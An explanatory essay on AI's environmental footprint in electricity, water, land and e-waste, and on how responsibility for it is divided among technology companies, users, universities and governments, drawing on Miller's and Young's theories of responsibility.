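# Who is responsible for AI's environmental footprint: large technology companies, or users and institutions as well

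## What AI consumes, and who takes part in producing the footprint

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as chatbots and image generators run on large numbers of specialised computers, which need electricity, water, land and mined materials. AI's environmental footprint consists of this resource use and the greenhouse gas emissions that result. The computers sit in data centres, which are buildings with their own power supply and cooling. Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI run the best-known AI services from these data centres.

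When a student types a question into a chatbot that their university pays for, answering it uses some electricity and evaporates some water. On one view, the companies that build and run the service are responsible for that, since they chose the machines, the site and the design of the product. On another, the student who asked and the university that bought the licence share the responsibility, because the companies build for customers. In June 2026 the United Nations (UN) Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on the major AI companies to disclose the full environmental impact of their systems and to power all data centres with renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations University (UNU), *UN Secretary-General Launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026). *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), the report from UNU's water and environment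 institute that inspired his call, assigns tasks to developers, governments, investors, and "users and enterprises".

### The chain behind one answer

The student decides whether to ask, in what form, and sometimes which model answers, since one platform may offer both a quick version and a slower one that computes for longer. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that requests for video or for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

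The university decided earlier whether to buy a service, from whom, and for how many people. It could also have limited use or made a small model the default, both of which Aczel and colleagues recommend to organisations.

The service provider, the company whose name is on the chatbot, decides which model answers the question and how long the answer is, unless the student asks for something else. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the UN information service's release on the report, states that product defaults settle most of these choices and that users never see them. Earlier, the model developer decided the model's size and structure and how much computation went into producing it.

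The data-centre operator picks the site, the chips, the cooling system and the power contracts. The choice of site alone can change the footprint of the student's question severalfold. According to Aczel and colleagues, a unit of electricity in France, Sweden or Switzerland has a carbon footprint about 90% below the world average, while in India it is 51% above. In Brazil, where hydropower dominates, the carbon footprint is 77% below average, but the water and land footprints are nearly three times the average.

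Electricity suppliers also contribute to the footprint by deciding which power stations to build and which to keep open. The operators of a coal-fired plant at Clover, Virginia, have postponed its retirement until 2045 as demand from data centres grows. National or local governments permit data centre sites and write the rules for connecting them to the grid. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015, and EirGrid, the national grid operator, stopped approving new ones around Dublin until 2028. These decisions often concern populated places. According to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), which presents the IEA's findings, 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States lie within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

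The miners and chip makers who supply the hardware also contribute to the footprint, as do the people who dismantle it. Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI infrastructure will produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030.

One organisation or person can be several of the seven parties at once. Google develops models, offers them to the public and operates the data centres that run them. Some data-centre developers in the United States plan to build their own gas-fired generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which would make them electricity suppliers too. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. A student who puts a question to a small model running on their own laptop is both user and operator for that question.

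Aczel and colleagues give a simple formula for the impact of AI in use:

impact = energy per query × number of queries × footprint of the grid

The developer and the provider largely determine the first factor, though the student's choice of task also affects it. Students and universities drive the second, as do providers when they build AI into products people already use. The third depends on operators, suppliers and governments. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result, no matter who does it. The formula leaves out the hardware and the making of the model.

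### Training and inference

Training is the process of making a model. The developer feeds enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal settings until its outputs improve, which can take weeks or months. The developer usually has to repeat this process with different configurations. Inference happens afterwards, each time the finished model computes an answer.

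A 10-watt lamp uses one watt-hour (Wh) of energy in six minutes, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1.3 GWh over 34 days. OpenAI has published no figure for its successor, GPT-4, but independent analysts estimate 50 to 70 GWh over 100 days. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, took a reported 21 GWh. These models are all old now, and Aczel and colleagues found no data on GPT-5's training.

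Answering a single prompt takes a tiny fraction of the energy used to train a model, but there are very many prompts. Aczel and colleagues put inference at 80 to 90% of AI's total energy use, citing an earlier benchmarking paper. They also calculate that ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day would use 383 GWh a year if the average prompt takes 0.42 Wh. At that rate, the prompts use as much electricity in about two months as training GPT-4 did. The estimate is rough because it treats every prompt as an ordinary text request and leaves out images and video.

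Both users and providers contribute to the footprint of inference. A student's question starts the computation, but the provider decides how much computation it triggers. Providers also run inference that nobody requested, as when a search engine places an AI summary above its results. Customers play a part in training too, in a sense, because developers train models expecting universities and others to pay to use them.

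### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh each) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's 2026 report, slightly more than France uses in a year. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and consumption in data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. World electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the news release that accompanied the report. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure and about 3% of world demand.

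These totals cover every kind of data centre, including those that run video streaming, online shopping, gaming, company records and ordinary cloud storage, and most of that work has little to do with AI. The IEA projects that AI-focused centres will triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030, according to the energy-industry publication Enlit. That implies they used roughly 155 TWh in 2025, about a third of the total. Aczel and colleagues put AI's consumption that year at about 93 TWh, a fifth of their total, using an estimate from the market-research firm Gartner. The IEA figure covers buildings used mainly for AI, while Gartner's covers AI workloads, and neither boundary is sharp, since AI also runs in conventional centres.

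AI also accounts for only part of the growth in data centres' electricity use. In *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report, the IEA attributes almost half of the projected increase from 2024 to 2030 to accelerated servers, which have specialised chips and are in demand mainly because of AI. Conventional servers and supporting equipment make up the rest. According to Down To Earth's summary of the same report, *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in a typical data centre, storage and networking about 5% each, and cooling 7% to 30%, depending on the site's efficiency.

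AI's total energy use is rising even though each task uses less. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search in the world, they would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Plain questions like the student's therefore do not explain the projected growth. The IEA attributes the rising demand to surging uptake and to new, far heavier uses, such as agents and video. Aczel and colleagues add that efficiency savings also increase demand, because people use a service more when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. The growth in heavier uses depends on decisions by both the companies that launch them and the customers who adopt them.

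### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which the operator must remove from the building. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review by an energy researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes three cooling loops. Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a second loop, usually of chilled water, and a third loop takes it outdoors. At many sites the third loop ends in a cooling tower, where fans draw air through falling warm water. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator must also drain some of it and top up the system.

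This is why "water use" has several meanings. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer. Masanet calls the water that reaches the data centre input, which can be less than withdrawal because pipes leak. Discharge is the part that leaves as wastewater. Consumption is input minus discharge, and in practice is mostly water that evaporates. A power station that draws river water past its equipment and straight back into the river withdraws a lot of water but consumes very little. In the published estimates that Masanet cites, withdrawals at power stations reach more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousand Wh), while consumption is less than 5.

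Operators can avoid evaporation with dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes. These have generally needed more electricity than evaporative cooling, though newer AI hardware that tolerates warm cooling liquid may reduce the difference. Masanet warns against taking "closed loop" to mean that a data centre uses no water. The loop that touches the chips may be sealed while a tower outside still evaporates water. Filling the sealed chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes only roughly as much water as three to eight average American homes use indoors in a year.

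All this is direct use. Indirect use occurs at the power stations that supply the data centre, through cooling and through evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. It usually makes up the larger part of an estimate and is harder to determine. American hydropower consumes 84 litres of water per kWh if analysts attribute all reservoir evaporation to electricity. The figure drops to about 4 if they subtract what would have evaporated before the dam existed and divide the rest among electricity, irrigation and the reservoir's other purposes.

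### The United Nations University's estimates

Aczel and colleagues calculated the most widely publicised totals for 2026 by multiplying electricity consumption by world-average factors for carbon, water and land.

| Scope | Electricity | Carbon (CO₂ equivalent) | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 (estimate) | 448 TWh | 189 million tonnes | 4.5 trillion litres | 6,900 km² |
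| All data centres, 2030 (projection) | 945 TWh | 399 million tonnes | 9.3 trillion litres | 14,500 km² |
| AI only, 2025 (estimate) | 93 TWh | 40 million tonnes | 0.9 trillion litres | 1,400 km² |
| AI only, 2030 (projection, if AI reaches 40% of the total) | 378 TWh | 158 million tonnes | 3.7 trillion litres | 5,700 km² |

The figures in the first two rows have been repeated most widely, sometimes with the wrong label. UNRIC headed its release with the statement that AI's water use would match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, but that figure is for all data centres. For AI alone, the report gives the needs of just over 500 million people, at a bare minimum of about 20 litres a day each.

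The carbon projection pessimistically assumes that the world's electricity will be no cleaner in 2030 than in 2025, since the totals for both years work out at about 0.42 kilograms per kWh. The IEA's electricity projection for 2030 is almost identical, but it expects data-centre emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which is lower than the carbon projection's total for 2030.

The water figures are weaker still. They cover only electricity generation and omit the data centres' own cooling towers, which makes the totals too low. But they also imply about 10 litres per kWh, at least twice what Masanet's sources give for non-hydroelectric power stations. Reservoir evaporation and water-intensive energy crops presumably account for much of the total, and another accepted way of counting could shrink it severalfold. Masanet scored 31 studies of data-centre water use against 22 criteria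 and gave this one the lowest mark on 18 of them, including its treatment of hydropower. He criticised every study in the set. When he combined the lowest assumptions he found in American studies, and then the highest, his totals for the United States in 2030 differed about 24-fold.

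## What it means to be responsible for a footprint

When people call Google responsible for the water its data centres evaporate, they may mean that the company used the water, that it was wrong to do so, or that it should do something about it now. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Much of the disagreement over AI's footprint arises because people argue for one claim and then conclude another.

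Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Blame is moral responsibility for a past wrong, and it requires control over what one did and knowledge of its effects. Remedial responsibility is the duty to reduce or repair a harm. It may fall on a party that is not to blame, as when a lifeguard has to rescue a swimmer who ignored the warning flags.

### A thank-you, an unrequested summary and a dry region

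A student who types "thank you" to a chatbot is causally responsible for a little more electricity use, because the message starts another computation. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a measurement of about 3 joules for each token (a word or part of a word) that an unoptimised language model produces. At that rate, a twenty-token reply from the chatbot takes 60 joules, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for six seconds. A model that reasons at length before replying would use more.

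Blame is harder to establish. The student had control, since nobody made them type the message. But few students know the figures, and whether that excuses them depends on why they don't know. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, imagines a driver who buys a car because reliable experts vouch for its low emissions, when the manufacturer has fooled the testing equipment. That driver has a good excuse. The student's excuse is weaker because no one deceived them, though they could not easily have looked up the footprint of their own message.

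People deserve blame only if they have done something wrong, and using electricity is not wrong in itself. *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with cars. Driving predictably causes emissions, but that does not make every journey unjustified, because we have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Thanking a chatbot has hardly any benefit, so it is perhaps slightly wasteful, but it is hard to call it worse than that. Any duty to make up for it is also slight. A user might drop the habit, though philosophers dispute whether one person's abstaining makes a difference.

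A user can set off a computation without being to blame for it. Suppose the student types a question into a search engine, and an AI summary that nobody asked for appears above the links. The student still contributed causally, because there would have been no summary without the search. But the search company decided that searches of this kind would trigger the computation, and the student had no chance to decline. The student may gain some control over time, since by the tenth summary they know what to expect, and if a setting turns summaries off, ignoring it is a choice of sorts. Even so, if anyone is to blame, it is the company, which knowingly chose to generate the summaries. The company can also fix the problem for everyone by changing a default, while the student can change only their own habits. It may reply that most people like the summaries, and that benefit has to be weighed too.

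Building a data centre in a dry region can greatly increase its water use. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for a German research project, report that the best data centres in cooler climates can use less than 1 litre of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while in hot, arid conditions the figure can reach 9. A site whose computers draw 100 megawatts would therefore use under 2.4 million litres a day in the first case and up to 21.6 million in the second. The company's customers contribute to this water use, and so does the government that permitted the site, but the company compared locations and could read the rainfall records, so it had both control and knowledge.

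This makes the company far more likely than the student to deserve blame, but it does not always deserve it. It may have installed dry coolers and accepted a higher electricity bill, or the residents may have agreed to the plan in return for something they wanted. Van Uffelen and colleagues observe that the people who bear AI's burdens usually have no part in the decisions, which private companies make as they please within the law. The charge against a company will therefore often be that it imposed a burden on people without asking them.

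If the region had been wet when the company built there, and the rains had failed fifteen years later, which no forecast had predicted, the company would not be to blame for choosing the site. But its cooling towers would still be evaporating the town's water, and it would be able to replace them. Most people would expect it to do so, or at least to help. Similarly, under strict liability, an owner may have to pay for accidental damage to a neighbour's property without having been at fault. So remedial responsibility must have grounds other than blame.

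### Miller's grounds for a duty to remedy

The political philosopher David Miller developed a leading account of remedial responsibility, the responsibility to put a bad situation right, mainly with world poverty in mind. He starts from a situation that it would be intolerable to leave as it is, and infers that we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for fixing it (quoted in Brooks, 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*). *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki, 2024) contrasts this with reparatory reasoning, which starts from who caused or profited from a harm and requires them to compensate the victims in proportion.

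A town that is running out of water clearly fits Miller's starting point. A tonne of carbon dioxide fits less obviously, because it deprives no one in particular. Miller (2008) still holds, in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, that those who could prevent dangerous warming and do nothing violate the human rights of the people it will hurt.

Miller looks for the responsible party among those connected to the people in need. Dzah's thesis on Miller's theory lists six kinds of connection. Two of them, causal responsibility and having to answer for the gains and losses one's actions produce, are similar enough to treat together as contribution. The other four are fault, benefit, capacity and community.

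The polluter pays principle assigns responsibility by contribution. A firm that pollutes a river with chemicals, for example, should clean it or compensate the people downstream. Miller thinks the principle is sound in itself, since it deters pollution and treats people as agents who answer for their effects on the world. The Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) gives two common objections: the polluters may be dead, or they may have been excusably ignorant. Neither has much force against AI companies, because the developers of the largest models are nearly all still in business and started decades after scientists had established that emissions warm the climate. A more serious difficulty is what Iwaki calls the disentanglement problem, which is that in a complex economic system it is nearly impossible to isolate how much any one agent contributed. It is much harder to say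 who is responsible for the pollution when a utility burns gas to power a data centre that answers a student's question under a university's licence than when a firm's pipe runs into a river.

Fault is a strongly intuitive but incomplete basis for deciding who has a duty to remedy a harm. It seems right that the careless should bear the burden before the careful, but nobody was at fault in the region that dried out unexpectedly, and the town would still need water.

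Basing responsibility on benefit would extend it to many more people. Iwaki reports the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that rich countries should carry environmental burdens at least to the extent of the unfair advantage they took in the past. A similar principle for AI would cover shareholders, the university that saves staff time and the student whose essay improves. This is especially appealing because, as van Uffelen and colleagues point out, the people who gain from AI usually live far from the places that supply its water. The objection is that people also benefit from things they never chose. An unrequested AI summary may save the student a minute, but it seems odd that they should owe anybody for it.

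Capacity is the principle that those best able to help should do so. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, illustrates it with the strongest swimmer on the beach, who seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. Ballivian reports Miller's objection that the principle mixes two things, how effectively someone can help and how great a burden helping would be for them. A town council that refuses a building permit protects the local aquifer very effectively, but it may lose tax revenue it badly needs. A large technology company could easily afford dry coolers. Capacity alone does not settle which of them should act. It also ignores how the problem arose, which is one reason to combine it with other principles. Caney (2009), for instance, gives the polluter pays principle an important role in dealing with climate change, argues that it has three limitations, and then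 discusses ability to pay.

Responsibility can also come from belonging to a community. Anyone who hears that a child is missing has a reason to join the search, but the child's parents have a further reason, and Miller thinks something similar holds among people of the same nation. Data centres use about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, and on this view an Irish firm might owe Irish households something that a foreign firm does not. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, objects that nations are not the only such communities, and that churches and professions can also meet Miller's tests. A university might too. A duty to one's own community also does little for outsiders, which is a problem in the case of AI because chatbot users seldom share a community with the people who live beside a cobalt mine.

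When these grounds conflict, Miller holds that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them and that we have to rely on our intuitions. This is the main weakness of his theory as a way of settling disputes. Two people could agree on every fact about AI's footprint and accept all five grounds, yet still disagree about who should act, because one gives more weight to contribution and the other to capacity. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, adds that even those who are to blame for causing a harm may escape the duty to remedy it. For example, a careless operator could drain an aquifer and a richer neighbour could have to pay to restore it.

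### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, cannot by itself deal with cases like the clothing industry. An American shop may sell a shirt that passed through an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several subcontractors, while the workers who made it suffer long hours and low pay. Under the liability model, only the particular agents whose voluntary and informed actions caused the harm are responsible. A factory boss who beats workers is guilty in this sense. But much of the harm arises because thousands of people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims, and no one can trace which action caused which part of it.

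Young proposes a social connection model for harms of this kind. Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to work to change those processes. The shopper has this responsibility even though buying a shirt was not wrong. It concerns what people should do together from now on, and it often involves questioning practices that everyone had regarded as normal.

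The student with the unrequested summary is in much the same position as the shopper. The student is not to blame, but takes part in a system that produces the footprint. On Young's view, people can meet this kind of responsibility only by acting with others, since a single shopper who boycotts suspect clothes does not change conditions in the factories. Searching less is therefore not the student's main duty. The student might instead join a campaign for an off switch, or press the university to ask about water and energy before it renews a licence.

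Young thinks that people with more power to influence the process have more responsibility. According to *Responsibility for Justice*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book she left unfinished at her death, she later added how privileged people are, what interest they have in change, and how well they can organise. A search company has a great deal of power over summaries. A university has less, but it buys for thousands of people. The residents of a dry region have the strongest interest in change, and Young accepts that this gives them a share of the responsibility, though it does not mean they are to blame.

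Parts of the AI supply chain seem to fit Young's definition of structural injustice, which covers only cases in which large groups of people live under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain. Schön and colleagues report that over 70% of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, often under poor regulation, and that informal recyclers of electronic waste face toxic exposure. Young's model fits less well where little harm occurs. In 2020 Google's data centre in Finland ran on 94% carbon-free energy and the one in Singapore on 4%, so the case for a shared duty may vary with where the computing happens.

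*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model leads people to play down guilt, and applies the objection to American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A company that knowingly drained a dry region's water could likewise excuse itself by saying that everybody shares the duty. Young keeps the liability model for wrongdoers, however, and says that finding some people guilty does not absolve the rest. That reply is adequate in theory, but a public debate that dwells on shared responsibility may still let the guilty off lightly.

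Gunnemyr (2020) argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that participation, the basis of Young's model, is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. The AI cases make this somewhat plausible. A wealthy person who has never used a chatbot could still help a town that is short of water, and it is not clear why they should be exempt. An employee whose manager insists on AI tools does participate, but it is not clear that this alone gives them a duty. The model may also overburden people, because they take part in many harmful processes. Young leaves them discretion about how much to do, which makes it hard to say when a user has done enough.

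### One tonne in several accounts

Miller and Young both allow several parties to have a duty at once. Adding another party need not reduce the duties of the others, and emissions accounting helps show why.

Companies commonly sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers their own emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 those elsewhere in their supply chain and among their customers. For example, a gas plant that emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour generates about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each tonne it emits. If a data-centre operator buys that electricity to answer a university's prompts, at 0.42 watt-hours each, it can answer about six million, ignoring cooling and transmission losses. The same tonne then counts as Scope 1 for the plant's owner, Scope 2 for the data-centre operator and Scope 3 for the university.

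The utility that owns the gas plant counts a tonne of its emissions under Scope 1. The data-centre operator counts the same tonne under Scope 2, and the university, if it reports on the services it buys, counts it under Scope 3. The three entries add up to three tonnes, although only one has entered the atmosphere. The scopes overlap on purpose, so that each organisation can see the emissions it is connected to and might be able to reduce. The utility could replace the gas plant with wind turbines, the operator could buy cleaner power or more efficient chips, and the university could choose a smaller model or ask fewer questions. If any one of them eliminates the tonne, it disappears from all three accounts. Assigning half of it to the utility and a quarter to each of the others would therefore understate what each could achieve.

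These entries record an organisation's connection to emissions, so a university that reports its tonne is not admitting blame. They also omit some emissions. Under one accepted method, an operator that buys renewable energy certificates can report little or nothing under Scope 2 while the gas plant supplying its electricity keeps burning gas. One expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues also complained that technology companies claim to be moving towards climate neutrality but leave out the services they sell to oil and gas firms, so Scope 3 emissions are overlooked.

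Blame may not be a fixed sum either. If two people together push a car over a cliff, each seems fully to blame, and neither can halve their blame by pointing to the other. The philosopher Seumas Miller (not to be confused with David Miller) goes further, arguing that a person can be fully responsible for a harm even if their contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Szigeti (2015), in *Seumas Miller*, objects that people deciding what to do should pay special attention to those of their actions that could by themselves cause or prevent a harm, and that Miller's view would erase this distinction. The objection is a reason not to treat the student's thank-you as equivalent to the choice of a dry site, but it does not show that only one party can be responsible.

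"Mainly companies" and "users too" can both be true, because companies can bear most of the responsibility while users bear some. The two positions conflict only if one side says "companies alone" or the other says "users just as much". Disputes about money, however, are about shares of a fixed total. If a new cooling system costs 20 million dollars, each dollar that customers pay reduces the operator's cost by a dollar.

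### How a shared duty gets lost

Miller warns that if we assign the duty to prevent climate change to "human beings collectively" and leave it there, no one has a defined obligation, and each can pass the responsibility to someone else. Rottenberg and colleagues describe how this happens with AI using the inaction triangle, a model they credit to Pierre Peyretou. Citizens blame the big AI companies for their lack of climate ambition, and may question whether they themselves are responsible when AI runs unseen inside websites and apps. The companies say they only respond to the needs of customers and other stakeholders, and politicians say they follow the wishes of citizens.

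Schön and colleagues describe a related problem, the accountability gap, drawing on earlier work by Falk and others. Different organisations in different countries mine the minerals, make the chips, run the data centres and sell the service, so each can claim that the most serious environmental damage lies outside its own responsibility. Distance makes this easier, because providers route requests between data centres in different regions, and the water is often lost in a different place from where the user receives the answer.

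These excuses are partly true. Young makes this point about sweatshops, where it is easy to shift blame because others really are responsible too. But the excuses respond to blame, and they do not remove a remedial duty. "Nobody told me" may explain what a user did in the past, but not what they should do after finding out. A company that points to customer demand is claiming that it had little control. This is sometimes a weak defence even against blame, because demand may explain why the company built another data centre but not why it chose a dry region.

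Even if everyone sees through the excuses, each party may still wait for the others to act. The proposed remedies address different parties. Rottenberg and colleagues want all the parties to act at the same time, and they offer tips to users while insisting that they do not mean to make individuals feel guilty. Schön and colleagues want governments to require environmental assessments before companies release models or expand infrastructure, with independent checks instead of self-reporting. They find that the literature names suppliers, cloud providers, model developers and policymakers as responsible, but does not name users.

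Miller would begin with states, because they can coordinate everyone else. If each person simply received an emissions target, each would have an incentive to exceed it and no one could stop them. He therefore proposes that an international agreement set targets for countries and each country then divide the work internally. It might tax the industries that produce most of the emissions, or it might give every citizen a carbon budget. For AI, those two policies correspond roughly to holding companies responsible and holding users responsible, and Miller would leave that choice to each country's democratic debate.

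## The argument that large technology companies bear most of the responsibility

People who hold the large technology companies mainly responsible for AI's footprint usually point out that these companies make the decisions, earn the money and could pay for improvements. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A party's responsibility for a footprint grows with its control over it, its benefit from the activity, and its capacity to reduce the harm.
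2. Large technology companies control the size of the models, the chips, the data-centre sites, the power contracts and the default settings.
3. They profit from AI.
4. They can afford the remedies.
5. No other party has as much control, benefit and capacity.
6. Therefore, large technology companies bear most of the responsibility.

The conclusion that large technology companies bear most of the responsibility does not follow without comparing them with other parties, because a company could control a great deal and a government could control even more.

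The argument works best for remedial responsibility, the duty to put harm right. Wealth has little to do with blame, because a rich company is no guiltier than a poor one for the same act. The argument can also avoid David Miller's problem of how to weigh conflicting grounds for remedial duties, since a party that ranks first on control, benefit and capacity ranks first however we weigh them.

### Control over the footprint

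In the 2025 Project Syndicate article *Why Frugal AI Alone Won't Fix AI's Energy Problem*, AI researcher Boris Ruf argues that AI's carbon footprint depends mostly on the model's architecture, the data centre's efficiency and the emissions from its electricity, all of which suppliers largely determine. Technology companies encourage academics and businesses to practise "frugal AI" by choosing the most energy-efficient model for each task. Ruf thinks this advice is useful but misses the main cause. He also expects users to lose influence as developers build AI into larger applications, because people find it harder to tell which of their actions set off a heavy computation. He adds that agents working together on a problem need even more computing power.

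Ruf doesn't measure which of these factors matters most, but the companies' own figures show how much their choices matter. Google's data centres use 0.09 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for each unit that reaches the computers, compared with an average of 0.54 in an industry survey, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), a summary by the company's sustainability chief. Amazon reports that its Trainium3 chip produces over five times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor. Companies also choose where they operate. Half the water that Microsoft withdrew in the year to June 2025 came from areas under high or extremely high water stress, according to its *Data Fact Sheet* (2026). Users did not choose those locations, though Microsoft may have had good reasons for them, such as being close to customers.

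Companies have more control over AI's footprint than any single user because their decisions apply to billions of requests. For one request, the user's choice can matter more. The IEA estimates that choosing video over text can multiply a request's energy use by hundreds or thousands. Moving a computation from an average Indian grid to a Swedish one, a choice the company makes, cuts its carbon footprint only about fifteenfold. All users together might match the company's control, but only if they acted together, and nobody is in a position to make that decision for them.

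The trend toward embedded AI that Ruf describes weakens the case against individual users more than it strengthens the case against large technology companies. If a university builds a language model into its student portal, much of the influence the student loses passes to the university, which decides which model the portal calls and when. A large technology company gains all of that influence only when it builds AI into its own products, as Google does with the summaries in its search engine.

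Ruf wants AI providers to publish standard figures, such as electricity per token, much as car makers label fuel efficiency. This would give customers back some influence, because they could compare services and suppliers would have to compete. He evidently thinks that users have a part to play, but that they cannot play it while providers keep their emissions data to themselves. The label he suggests could mislead, however. Fuel labels work because drivers want to cover distance, but AI users want answers, and models can use very different numbers of tokens to produce them. If one model uses 1 joule per token and takes 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while another uses 3 joules per token and takes 100, the first looks three times better on the label but uses more than three times as much energy.

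### Profit and the means to pay

Microsoft's revenue nearly doubled between its 2020 and 2025 financial years, from 143 to 282 billion dollars, and Amazon's cloud division grew by 20% in 2025. AI accounts for only part of this growth. Users also benefit in ways that company accounts don't record, such as the hour a student saves on an essay. Across hundreds of millions of people, such gains could exceed the companies' profits. But each user's gain is small, while the profits go to a few firms and their shareholders. Profit is therefore a reason to hold a company more responsible than any one user, but it does not show that companies benefit more than users as a whole.

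The premise about capacity is stronger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about 410 billion dollars on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as 740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Some of that money pays for things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* cites reports that Meta alone plans to spend 600 billion dollars on AI by 2028.

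Environmental measures look cheap beside large technology companies' capital spending. Google bought a renewable energy developer for 4.75 billion dollars, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). That is a little over 2% of the 205 billion dollars its parent company, Alphabet, may spend on capital projects in 2026. A company spending at this level could build somewhat less and use the difference for cleaner power or dry coolers. Its spending does not prove that it has money to spare, since it may have borrowed the money or promised it to chip suppliers.

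A large technology company has more control and capacity than any single user and benefits more, so its remedial responsibility is greater however we weigh these factors. The comparison with governments is less clear, because a government can impose rules on all the companies at once. If "most" means more than half, the argument assumes a fixed total of responsibility, and neither blame nor remedial duty seems to work like that. If it means more than any other party, the argument has a good chance of succeeding, unless governments bear more.

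### Customer demand and the rebound effect

Amazon says it added more data-centre capacity in 2025 than any other company "to meet strong customer demand". On this view, an AI company is like a bakery that burns gas because people want bread, and it would be odd to hold the baker responsible for most of the gas and the people who eat the bread for hardly any.

The comparison fits some AI services better than others. A university that pays for a chatbot licence, or a programmer who sets an agent to work for hours, clearly wants the computation. The student with the unrequested summary asked only for search results, so the number of summaries shown is weak evidence of how many people want them. A fairer test would be to leave the feature off by default and count how many people switch it on. Companies publish too little about energy use for outsiders to work out how much of it comes from such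 features, so we cannot say how much of AI's footprint the demand objection applies to.

Companies also influence demand. By making each answer cheaper to produce, they set off the rebound effect, which economists measure as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. Suppose a university's AI service uses 100 kilowatt-hours a month, and a new chip halves the energy per answer. If use stayed the same, consumption would fall to 50 kilowatt-hours. If cheaper answers led staff and students to ask for 40% more of them, consumption would fall only to 70. The university would lose 20 of the 50 kilowatt-hours it expected to save, a rebound of 40%. If they asked for two and a half times as many answers, consumption would rise to 125 kilowatt-hours, a rebound of 150%. A rebound above 100% is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the point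 about coal in 1865.

AI's total energy use has grown even though each task uses less energy. The IEA puts the yearly fall in energy per task at tenfold and the 2025 growth in energy consumption by AI-focused data centres at 50%. If both figures applied to the same work, the amount of work would have grown about fifteenfold that year. At Google, data centres became more efficient in 2025 while the company's electricity demand rose by 37%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Microsoft's electricity use per million dollars of revenue rose from 75 megawatt-hours in its 2020 financial year to 131 in 2025.

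The rebound effect may not have caused all this growth. Models also became more capable, and many people would have started using them even if the energy per answer had stayed the same. To measure the rebound, we would need to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, which nobody can observe.

The rebound effect gives the demand objection some support, because cheaper answers increase use only if people want more of them. But it also counts against the companies, which set the prices and plan their data centres on the expectation that use will grow. They can therefore foresee that a more efficient chip will probably not reduce their total consumption. With Trainium3, Amazon could produce the same number of tokens with a fifth of the electricity, or five times as many with the same electricity. It chooses between these options when it decides how much capacity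 to build, and it added more than 1.2 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025.

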